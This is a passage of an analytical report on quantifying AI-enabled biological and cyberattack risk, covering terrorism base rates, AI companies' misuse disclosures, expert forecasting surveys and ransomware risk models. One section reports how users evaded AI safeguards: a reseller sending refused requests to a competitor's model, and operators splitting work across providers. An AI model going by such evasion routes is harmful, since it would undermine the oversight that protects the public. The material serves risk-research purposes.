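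A broader definition gives analysts more data, but they then have to estimate how often a small event becomes a large one. The Maryland data contain 28 biological attacks or attempts in 35 years, or 0.8 a year. None was a catastrophe, so the upper bound on the chance that an attempt becomes one is about 10%. Multiplying 0.8 by 10% gives an upper bound of 8% a year, the same as counting 35 years without a catastrophe. Counting attempts therefore adds no information about catastrophes, and it requires assuming that someone with a small amount of toxin was making the same kind of attempt as someone trying to start an epidemic.

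New technology makes the record even less useful. Suppose the annual rate of catastrophes before AI was 0.06, at the top of the plausible range. That could mean ten attempts a year, each with a 0.6% chance of success, or one attempt every ten years with a 60% chance. The historical record is consistent with both, but AI would affect them very differently. If AI made each of the ten annual attempts ten times as likely to succeed, the rate would rise to 0.6 a year. With only one attempt every ten years, even certain success would raise it to just 0.1. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether attacks have been rare because they are difficult or because few people intend them. AI could remove much of the difficulty without making more people want to kill, although an easier method might also attract people who would otherwise have chosen a different weapon.

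An analyst could instead count only the years since the public gained access to capable chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are about four such years, which gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Even those years are not really comparable, because the models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2022.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Researchers can get more out of the record by using attacks that killed fewer people to estimate the chance of larger ones. Deaths from terrorism have a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill few people, but very deadly attacks are much more common than they would be under, say, a normal distribution. One model of such a tail is a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least $x$ people is

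$$S(x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the death toll at which the tail starts, $S(x)$ is a share of the attacks in the tail, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly larger attacks become rarer.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this approach in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 was. Their data covered 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data, so that it would not influence the estimate of its own probability. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500 people.

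In a simplified version of their calculation, the tail starts at ten deaths and $\alpha$ is 2.4. The chance that an attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is then $274.9^{-1.4}$, or about one in 2,600. There were 994 attacks in the tail, so the chance of at least one that large over the 40 years is about 32%.

The full method also allows for uncertainty about the fit. Clauset and Woodard built a new data set the same size as the original by drawing attacks from it at random, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted the tail again, calculated the chance of an attack on the scale of September 11, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. The average of the 10,000 results is their estimate, and the spread gives a 90% interval. Because several types of tail fitted the data about equally well, they reported results for each.

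| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

Their headline estimate of 11–35%, or roughly 0.3% to 1.1% a year, is the range of best guesses across the models. The confidence intervals in the table are wider, running from 6% to 67%. When they used another database that defines terrorism more broadly, the power-law estimate rose to 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. That database includes a massacre of 1,180 people during the Rwandan genocide, which the main one leaves out.

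Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed number of attacks. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard gave a 4–12% chance of another attack on this scale if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, but 19–46% if there were 2,000.

The journal published several responses. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In four of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time, as they should. In the other two, the figures were only 64% and 71%. Cui, Rohe and Zhang also objected to treating each death toll as an independent draw from a distribution that never changes. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that other respondents questioned this assumption too. Clauset and Woodard accepted that it could not be strictly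 true, but thought it reasonable for worldwide data over several decades.

Extrapolating from past attacks is much less reasonable for biological attacks, because some biological weapons can spread to people who were nowhere near the attack, and a curve fitted to bombings and shootings contains no information about contagion. When Clauset and Woodard analysed each type of weapon separately, they put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 at 2.3% over the 40 years, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. Even this estimate combines biological weapons with chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person.

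Extending the simplified power law to epidemic-scale death tolls gives a chance of about 2.5 in a million per year that a terrorist attack kills at least a million people. Righetti's estimate for an epidemic started by an individual or small group, with a central death toll of 2.5 million, is hundreds of times higher. This difference does not show that he is wrong, because the largest attack used to fit the power law killed about 500 people, and the calculation extends it to a death toll 2,000 times as large.

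A heavy tail also makes expected harm hard to estimate, because the calculation needs an average death toll per successful attack. For international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated $\alpha$ at 1.93. A power law with $\alpha$ of 2 or less has no finite average, so the expected harm would depend on the maximum death toll the analyst assumed.

### What AI companies have seen

AI companies can observe some misuse before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases of biological research that the company found concerning. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

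None of the five was a known attempt at an attack. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another user had Claude draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research, which took about an hour. Two cases involved designing toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Such work can lead to treatments or weapons, and the conversations alone may not show which the user wants. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

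In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons, which are more relevant to murder than to mass killing. Experts who reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers to be dangerously accurate. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when a threat is credible, but in these cases it banned the users without doing so. Pearl notes that the report does not fully explain how the company detected these conversations, so it's hard to know what share of such questions the "hundreds" represent.

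Other tallies are even less suitable for estimating biological risk. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users between February 2024 and October 2025, but its examples are scams, hacking, influence operations and government repression. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the ChatGPT story. The entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (OECD, 2026), is an AI-written summary with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. It does not independently confirm the newspaper's report.

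All these counts leave out undetected misuse, and there are many ways to avoid detection. In one of Anthropic's cases, a reseller gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The reseller used a service that does not retain conversations, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people using different companies' models for different parts of an operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part. None of these companies can see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

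Five known cases of serious misuse suggest about ten in total if a company detects half of them, but about 500 if it detects 1%. Without an estimate of the detection rate, a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. The detected cases are probably also unrepresentative, since the users who are easiest to catch may be among the least dangerous. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make their work look like ordinary science.

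The reports are still useful for checking assumptions. Anthropic's cases show that some trained scientists with laboratory access want to use these models for risky research and will evade restrictions to do it. Risk estimates that consider only novices leave these scientists out, and controlled trials provide the least evidence about them.

### Whether AI made a difference

Even a confirmed attack by someone who had used AI would not show that AI made it possible. Pearl describes a reported case of members of the armed group Boko Haram asking a chatbot how to modify motorcycles that they then used in an attack. He thinks a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or just make existing information easier to find.

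Uplift gives a way to put a number on this. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are again the chances of success without and with AI, and AI never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of successful AI users who needed the AI is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

If AI doubles the chance of success, half of the successful users would have succeeded anyway. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42, in which case about 70% would have succeeded anyway. A chat log can't show which group a person belongs to, because it doesn't record what they would have done without the model.

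Counting how many attackers used AI also would not settle whether it raises their chance of success. Suppose half of all would-be attackers use chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on their chance of success, about half of successful attackers would be chatbot users; if chatbots doubled it, about two thirds would be. Telling these shares apart would take dozens of successful attacks, which we hope will never happen.

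Companies sometimes estimate uplift by reading the conversations. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, partly because the person had used only its weaker models. This seems plausible, but there was no comparison group, and a company has an interest in the answer. Companies also rarely learn how a project turns out, because they can no longer see the work after they ban the account. Anthropic learned that one of the virus projects in the reseller case had continued, but only because the operator regained access within days of being banned.

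## Expert forecasts and how accurate they have been

Trials and misuse reports leave out much of what a risk estimate needs, such as how many people will attempt an attack in 2028 and how many attackers safeguards will stop. Analysts usually fill these gaps by asking experts for estimates, which is called expert elicitation when it follows a structured procedure. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether these estimates are right, so most evidence about their accuracy comes from related questions with known answers.

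### How structured elicitation works

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first investigate each question alone and give a private estimate. A facilitator then shows them their group's anonymous estimates, and they discuss their reasons and any differences in how they understood the question. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, for example by averaging them. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, so a senior or talkative member has less influence over the result.

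For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. This format makes people less overconfident than asking for a range at a fixed confidence level. Because one expert may be 60% confident in a range and another 90%, the facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level, often 80%. If $b$ is the best guess, $l$ and $u$ are the low and high values and $c$ is the confidence in per cent, the new limits are

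$$L = b - (b-l)\times\frac{80}{c} \qquad\qquad U = b + (u-b)\times\frac{80}{c}$$

Suppose an expert puts the annual chance of some attack at 0.3%, with a range from 0.1% to 1% and 60% confidence. Converting this to an 80% range gives about 0.03% to 1.2%. If the expert's low value were 0.01%, the formula would give a negative probability, and the facilitator would have to cut the range off at zero. The conversion was designed for ordinary quantities, and stretching the range on a logarithmic scale would make more sense for very small probabilities.

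Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish a survey would find. They divided 76 people into eight groups and later compared the estimates with the measured values for 13 questions. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, close to the target of 80%. Of the 44 people who changed any of their best guesses, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the gain came from clearing up misunderstandings. For example, one participant corrected an estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6, and the true value was 0.14.

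After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so nobody could have picked out the best individuals in advance. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, more confident people are also no more accurate on average. These findings favour asking a varied group over looking for the single best expert.

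The reef questions were much easier than questions about AI misuse, though. Participants could look up past measurements for many of them, and the answers arrived within months. Elicitation for AI risk is also slow. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field.

To check their expert reviews, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This is good evidence that he was reading carefully, but he could still have accepted other wrong figures, especially if they matched what most people in his field believe.

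### A median of 0.3% a year

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has run two surveys on AI and biological risk. The first, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first unconditionally and then assuming AI had gained certain abilities. The institute summarizes the main results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

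| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row are a requirement to keep the weights of leading models private, protections against jailbreaks, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The forecast is that together they would remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds in that scenario. This is encouraging, but nobody tested the measures.

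The forecast in the third row is slightly lower than the one in the second, though one would expect it to be much higher. The second row assumes only a high test score, which is a sign that AI might help people make a virus, while the third assumes that half of all non-experts could actually make one. Perhaps respondents thought that an AI that could match top virologists would also help experts or find worse pathogens. They may also have had only a rough sense that AI would make the risk several times higher, and given a similar number for any alarming scenario.

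A median also does not show how much people disagree. In the institute's second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200.

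With a spread this wide, how the answers are combined can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose five experts say 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, the plain average is 1.3%, and the average on a scale of powers of ten is 0.1%. The plain average depends mostly on the most worried expert, while the median would stay the same even if that expert had said 50%.

### Two forecasts with known answers

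Respondents to the first survey predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In the second survey, respondents predicted the success rates in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before seeing the results.

| Question | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the top virology team? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
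| How many novices with AI will complete the core tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
| How many novices with only the internet will do so? | 12% | 6.6% |

Forecasters expected AI to match experts on a written test later than it did, and they expected it to help people in a laboratory trial more than it did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, raising or lowering all expert forecasts would not correct both. Knowing the test result in advance might have made forecasters' predictions for the trial even worse.

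The forecast for the AI group was too high by more than chance can explain. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate between about 1.4% and 13%, so even a forecast of 16% would have been too high. The 12% forecast for the internet group was closer. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with true rates up to about 15%. The respondents' main error was therefore about the effect of AI, and they were perhaps only a little too optimistic about novices in general.

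The test result is also a check on the conditional forecasts. If $q$ is a person's probability that AI will match the top team by early 2026, and $r$ is the risk they would expect if it did not, consistent beliefs require

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q)\times r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ is at most 20%. Someone who gave both median answers must have thought it fairly unlikely that AI would reach that level so soon. When it did, in April 2025, that person should have raised their estimate of the annual risk to about 1.5%.

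The second survey took place after AI had passed the test, and its median was still 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about the result or may have decided that the test was less meaningful than it had sounded. Their estimate was quite different from the first group's forecast for that outcome. This matters because conditional forecasts are an obvious way to turn a test score into a risk estimate.

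### Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists

Parry and colleagues compared the three groups in the second survey.

| Group | Number of people | Forecast for internet only | Forecast for internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | in between | in between |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, even though the virologists knew the most about laboratory work. People who do these tasks every day may find it hard to imagine how often beginners fail. The virologists did expect a smaller relative benefit from AI, forecasting a rise from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters forecast a doubling.

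The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. They also resampled the respondents many times to see whether the order of the groups would change. The order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples, which they consider robust, but it could have changed in nearly a quarter of them.

Their ranking of individuals is slightly stronger evidence. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and identified the 15 most accurate people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. If all three groups had been equally accurate, there would have been about a 1.5% chance of no virologists making the top 15. But the questions all concerned a single trial, so they are closer to one test than to 12. Anyone who tends to give low numbers would have done well on a trial where few people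 succeeded, and might do badly on the next one.

### How the trial changed risk forecasts

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 people answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose trial forecasts had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

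A modest change seems reasonable. The trial had shown that mid-2025 models gave novices less help than expected, but the question was about 2028, and it covered accidents as well as deliberate attacks. States and experienced scientists could also cause such an outbreak, and the trial provided almost no information about them.

Parry and colleagues also asked how people's estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

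The forecasters therefore thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would little more than double the risk. They may have expected about a third of the risk to rise in proportion to novices' success and the rest to stay the same. A fivefold increase in that third would bring the total to about 2.3 times the original risk. Nobody asked respondents whether they reasoned this way, but the calculation shows why an analyst shouldn't multiply a total risk estimate by an uplift ratio.

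After seeing the results, the median respondent expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Respondents may have given too much weight to a single disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models already avoid several mistakes that held the participants back, and forecasters recently badly underestimated the speed of progress on the virology test.

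The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. This range shows how much respondents disagreed with each other, not how uncertain they were about the result. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from two to ten successes in a group that size.

### The Lugar survey

In 2004 and 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 specialists in security and arms control, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a median estimate of 20%, and an average of 32.6%, for the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years. Of the 79 people who answered this question, three put the chance below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

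Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey almost two decades later, in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and judged that the experts had predicted poorly. None of the biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks the survey asked about had happened.

That judgement is fair for the people who were nearly certain of an attack, but the record is weaker evidence against the typical answer. A 20% chance of an attack leaves an 80% chance of none. The median estimates for ten years were 20% for a nuclear attack, 20% for a biological one, 15% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one. If these were correct and the risks were independent, the chance of no attack of any kind in ten years would be

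$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \times 0.6 \approx 33\%$$

At the same rates, the chance of 19 quiet years would be about 12%. It would be about 5% using the average answers instead of the medians. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but it took almost 20 years and four kinds of attack to establish even this much. (Lugar warned that the four risks were not independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, a long quiet period is more likely than this calculation suggests.)

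Booker and colleagues found clearer problems in the answers themselves. In the 651 individual estimates they reconstructed from the published charts, the type of attack and the length of the forecast accounted for only 8% of the variation. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between respondents, which would mean the result depended more on who answered than on what they were asked.

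Many respondents also seem to have chosen 50%. About 12% of the estimates fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4% in each of the ranges on either side. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and averaging the estimates counts those answers as forecasts of an even chance. Lugar did not ask for ranges or reasons, which might have revealed what these respondents meant. Booker and colleagues recommend asking for both.

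Lugar made clear that his survey was not a scientific poll, and he and his staff had chosen the respondents. Most people who used the numbers ignored this. Booker and colleagues found that only 14 of the 119 documents citing the survey rejected its methods or results. Another 15 raised concerns but used the figures anyway. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

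Newer forecasts can spread in the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups considered biology less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) called the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes and used them in an economic model. The forecasts may well have been the best available, but a reader who sees only the output of such a model can't easily tell how much of it rests on opinion.

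### Why a good record may not carry over

A person's record on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of how well they estimate small probabilities. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of five on every rare event and still win a tournament.

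Waiting for more outcomes doesn't solve this problem, because even decades without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish between rates this low. Researchers could get more outcomes by pooling forecasts of many unrelated rare events, but if 1,000 forecasts of 0.3% were correct, only about three of the events would be expected to happen. They would also have to assume that people who are good at estimating the risk of a dam failure, for example, are good at estimating the risk of bioterrorism.

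The second survey allows a more direct comparison between answers to checkable questions and risk estimates. If predicting the trial well had depended on the same knowledge as estimating the risk of an outbreak, the people who predicted the trial most accurately should have agreed more about that risk. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their risk estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. That range was narrower than the one for all respondents, but its upper end was still more than 70 times its lower end. Their median estimate was 0.18%, fairly close to everyone else's 0.3%.

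The trial only approximates what an attacker would do. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, another version of Righetti's article for METR, cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. A forecaster could therefore predict every trial's result correctly and still be wrong about the risk.

Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ experts is only as good as averaging

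$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 46 experts are worth about two. Even with a correlation of 0.2, they are worth fewer than five. This may be why Hemming and colleagues found that combining all 58 people who completed both rounds was no more accurate than using groups of five to nine.

Separate studies can also involve some of the same people. The survey of Righetti's reviewers, which produced a median estimate of 0.1% a year for a narrower kind of attack, is not fully independent of the institute's 0.3% estimate. Righetti is an author of the institute's first study, and he thanks the institute for helping to run a forecasting survey for his model. This is not improper in such a small field, but two estimates from overlapping groups should count for less than two unrelated ones.

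Comparing estimates also requires close attention to wording. The institute's question covers any human-caused epidemic, and the second survey explicitly included laboratory accidents. Righetti's estimate covers only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups. The two estimates could be compatible or badly inconsistent, depending on how much of the 0.3% comes from accidents and states. Lugar's question was less clear, because "major" and "numerous fatalities" could mean a dozen deaths to one person and 10,000 to another. Hemming and colleagues had the agencies that collected the data check all their questions for clarity, but two still turned out to be ambiguous.

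People's answers also depend on numbers they have recently seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has just put the baseline risk at 0.3% may adjust that figure for each new scenario instead of estimating each risk from scratch. The institute's first survey had 13 scenarios about AI capabilities, and seeing so many may have led respondents to think their answers should go up. Vivid, memorable events can also influence answers, and many of Lugar's respondents answered only about three years after September 11 and the anthrax letters.

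Convergence between forecasts is hard to interpret when respondents may be anchoring on each other's answers. In the second round of the later survey, respondents saw each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, and their risk estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus. Some of it may reflect what respondents learned from the trial, but some may have come from moving towards the middle of the group. The reef study showed that discussion can improve accuracy, but its researchers could check the answers, which nobody can do for the risk of an epidemic.

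Expert surveys may also overestimate the risk because of who responds. People who believe that biological attacks are likely have more reason to become biosecurity experts, and their work seems more valuable when the risk seems higher. Critics of the Lugar survey raised this objection, and it could also apply to the institute's first survey, which recruited some of its experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity. The superforecasters in that survey gave estimates similar to the experts', which is some evidence against a large bias, although they may have relied on the experts' published work.

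### AI models as simulated experts

Suitable experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers now ask AI models for the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, ranks human specialists as the most valid source but also discusses skilled forecasters as partial substitutes and AI models as a possible supplement or replacement. Recent work encouraged the workshop's participants because AI models' estimates correlated strongly with those of human experts or with known answers.

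Murray and colleagues instructed a model to answer as five cybersecurity specialists. One was an experienced leader of a "red team", which attacks an organisation's systems to test its defences. For each estimate, the model first analysed what an AI would need to be able to do to complete a certain benchmark task. It then proposed a plausible range, checked it for overconfidence or underconfidence, and compared the result with real-world expectations. The researchers averaged the five answers.

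Barrett, Murray and colleagues used the same approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce thousands of values for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They tried showing the simulated experts each other's answers and asking again, as the IDEA protocol does with people. This made no significant difference, so they used a single round. One human specialist then checked the estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

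The simulated experts passed several checks. They correctly identified which hacking tasks were harder, estimated a greater effect for AI that could complete harder tasks, and changed their estimates in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences improved. When Murray and colleagues based the estimates on each of two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

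These checks would catch a model that guessed at random, but not one that was consistently wrong. An estimator that always gave ten times the true value would rank tasks correctly, respond sensibly to changes and give consistent answers that correlated perfectly with the truth. A risk estimate depends on the values themselves being accurate, and none of these checks measures that.

Comparing simulated experts with human experts is useful only to the extent that the humans are right. The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts in both trends and reasoning, but less closely with the other. On one risk model, they expected AI that could solve every task in a hacking benchmark to provide considerably less help than human experts expected. Without a known answer, nobody can tell whose estimate was closer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree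 and both be wrong.

Five personas are also much less varied than five people, because they share training data and probably many mistakes, even when the prompt gives them different job titles. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, five of them would give about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Averaging would remove some of the random variation between answers but leave nearly all of the shared error. The lack of improvement from a second round is consistent with this, since discussion helps mainly when participants know different things.

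One advantage of AI models over human experts is that researchers can test them on thousands of questions at little cost. But it is hard to find questions whose answers the model hasn't already read. A model trained after early 2026 may know the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, so a correct "forecast" of them wouldn't show that it can predict. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions for future trials of AI help with cyberattacks before the results exist, which would be a fair test for both human and simulated experts.

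## Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals attack computer systems every day, and police, insurers and security firms record some of the results. Modellers can therefore start from data on past attempts and losses, whereas such data barely exist for biological attacks. This makes cybercrime a good place to try combining attempts, success rates and harm into one estimate of the risk that AI adds.

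Data on cyberattacks are plentiful but poor. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations. Definitions of an attempt also vary between sources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) If about 3,000 people were responsible, each made more than 160,000 attempts on average and succeeded only a handful of times. The figure probably includes every automated scan and email, so modellers can't use it to estimate how often a serious attempt succeeds.

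### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, choose an attack scenario, break it into parts and estimate what each part would be if the attackers had no help from AI. They then pick a measure of AI ability, estimate how each part changes as that ability improves, and combine the results. They have applied this method to nine kinds of attack. Their most detailed example is a criminal group of about ten people that uses ransomware against businesses with 75 to 250 employees.

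A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues started from categories that allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they kept a few that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to be affected by AI. Selecting scenarios that AI is likely to affect is sensible for finding dangers, but the average uplift across the nine models is therefore probably higher than the average across all cybercrime.

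Next, the modellers decompose the risk by estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They break down the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories. They include only the steps an attack needs to succeed.

For the baseline, the team had to estimate the number of ransomware groups from scattered sources. It assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger gangs, and that 200 of them are groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those 200 groups target businesses of the right size, that 40% of the groups left both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

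The team estimated attempts per group in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The two higher figures both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so they are not independent checks. The central values imply that 10 groups make 200 attempts each and succeed in 10% of them, for a total of 200 successful break-ins a year. If 30% of victims pay and the average ransom is $100,000, the groups collect about $6 million a year, and victims also have to pay for recovery.

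The fourth step is to choose risk indicators, which are measurable results that stand in for AI's ability to help. The study uses two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. To estimate uplift, the modellers ask experts how likely an attacker with full access to an AI is to get through a given step of the attack if a certain task is the hardest that the AI can reliably solve. Repeating the question for harder tasks produces a curve that links benchmark results to each part of the model. The sixth step combines these estimates and their ranges into a distribution of annual losses.

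### Steps, routes and random draws

When an attack needs every step to succeed, the steps' probabilities multiply, so small gains compound. Anterola and colleagues reproduce seven values from the ransomware model, which range from 50% to 90% and multiply to 8.4%. If AI made every step a tenth more likely to succeed, for example raising 50% to 55%, the overall chance would nearly double, to 16%. Making the hardest step certain would have about the same effect, so a model can add a lot of risk without greatly improving the odds of any single step.

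Some steps have alternative routes. If an attacker can try $m$ independent routes, and any one is enough, the chance of getting through is

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m)$$

If an attacker can try two independent routes, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failure alerts the victim, the attacker's best option is the 30% route. If AI then raises the weaker route from 20% to 50%, the chance of success rises from 44% to 65% for an attacker who can try both, and from 30% to 50% for one who has to choose.

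Routes are often not independent. A company that trains its staff well may also install security updates quickly, so an attacker who fails by one route is more likely to fail by the other. In the extreme case where the 20% route works only against companies that the 30% route would also have breached, an attacker with both routes still has only a 30% chance of success.

The inputs are uncertain, so the modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs to obtain a distribution of the output. A small invented example shows what this adds. Suppose that there are either 1,000 or 3,000 attempts a year, that either 5% or 15% succeed, and that each success costs either $100,000 or $500,000. All these values are equally likely and independent. The eight combinations give these annual losses:

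| Attempts | Chance of success | Loss at $100,000 each | Loss at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | $5 million | $25 million |
| 1,000 | 15% | $15 million | $75 million |
| 3,000 | 5% | $15 million | $75 million |
| 3,000 | 15% | $45 million | $225 million |

The average loss is $60 million but the median is $35 million, and there is a one in eight chance of a loss above $100 million. A simulation does the same calculation with thousands of draws from continuous ranges.

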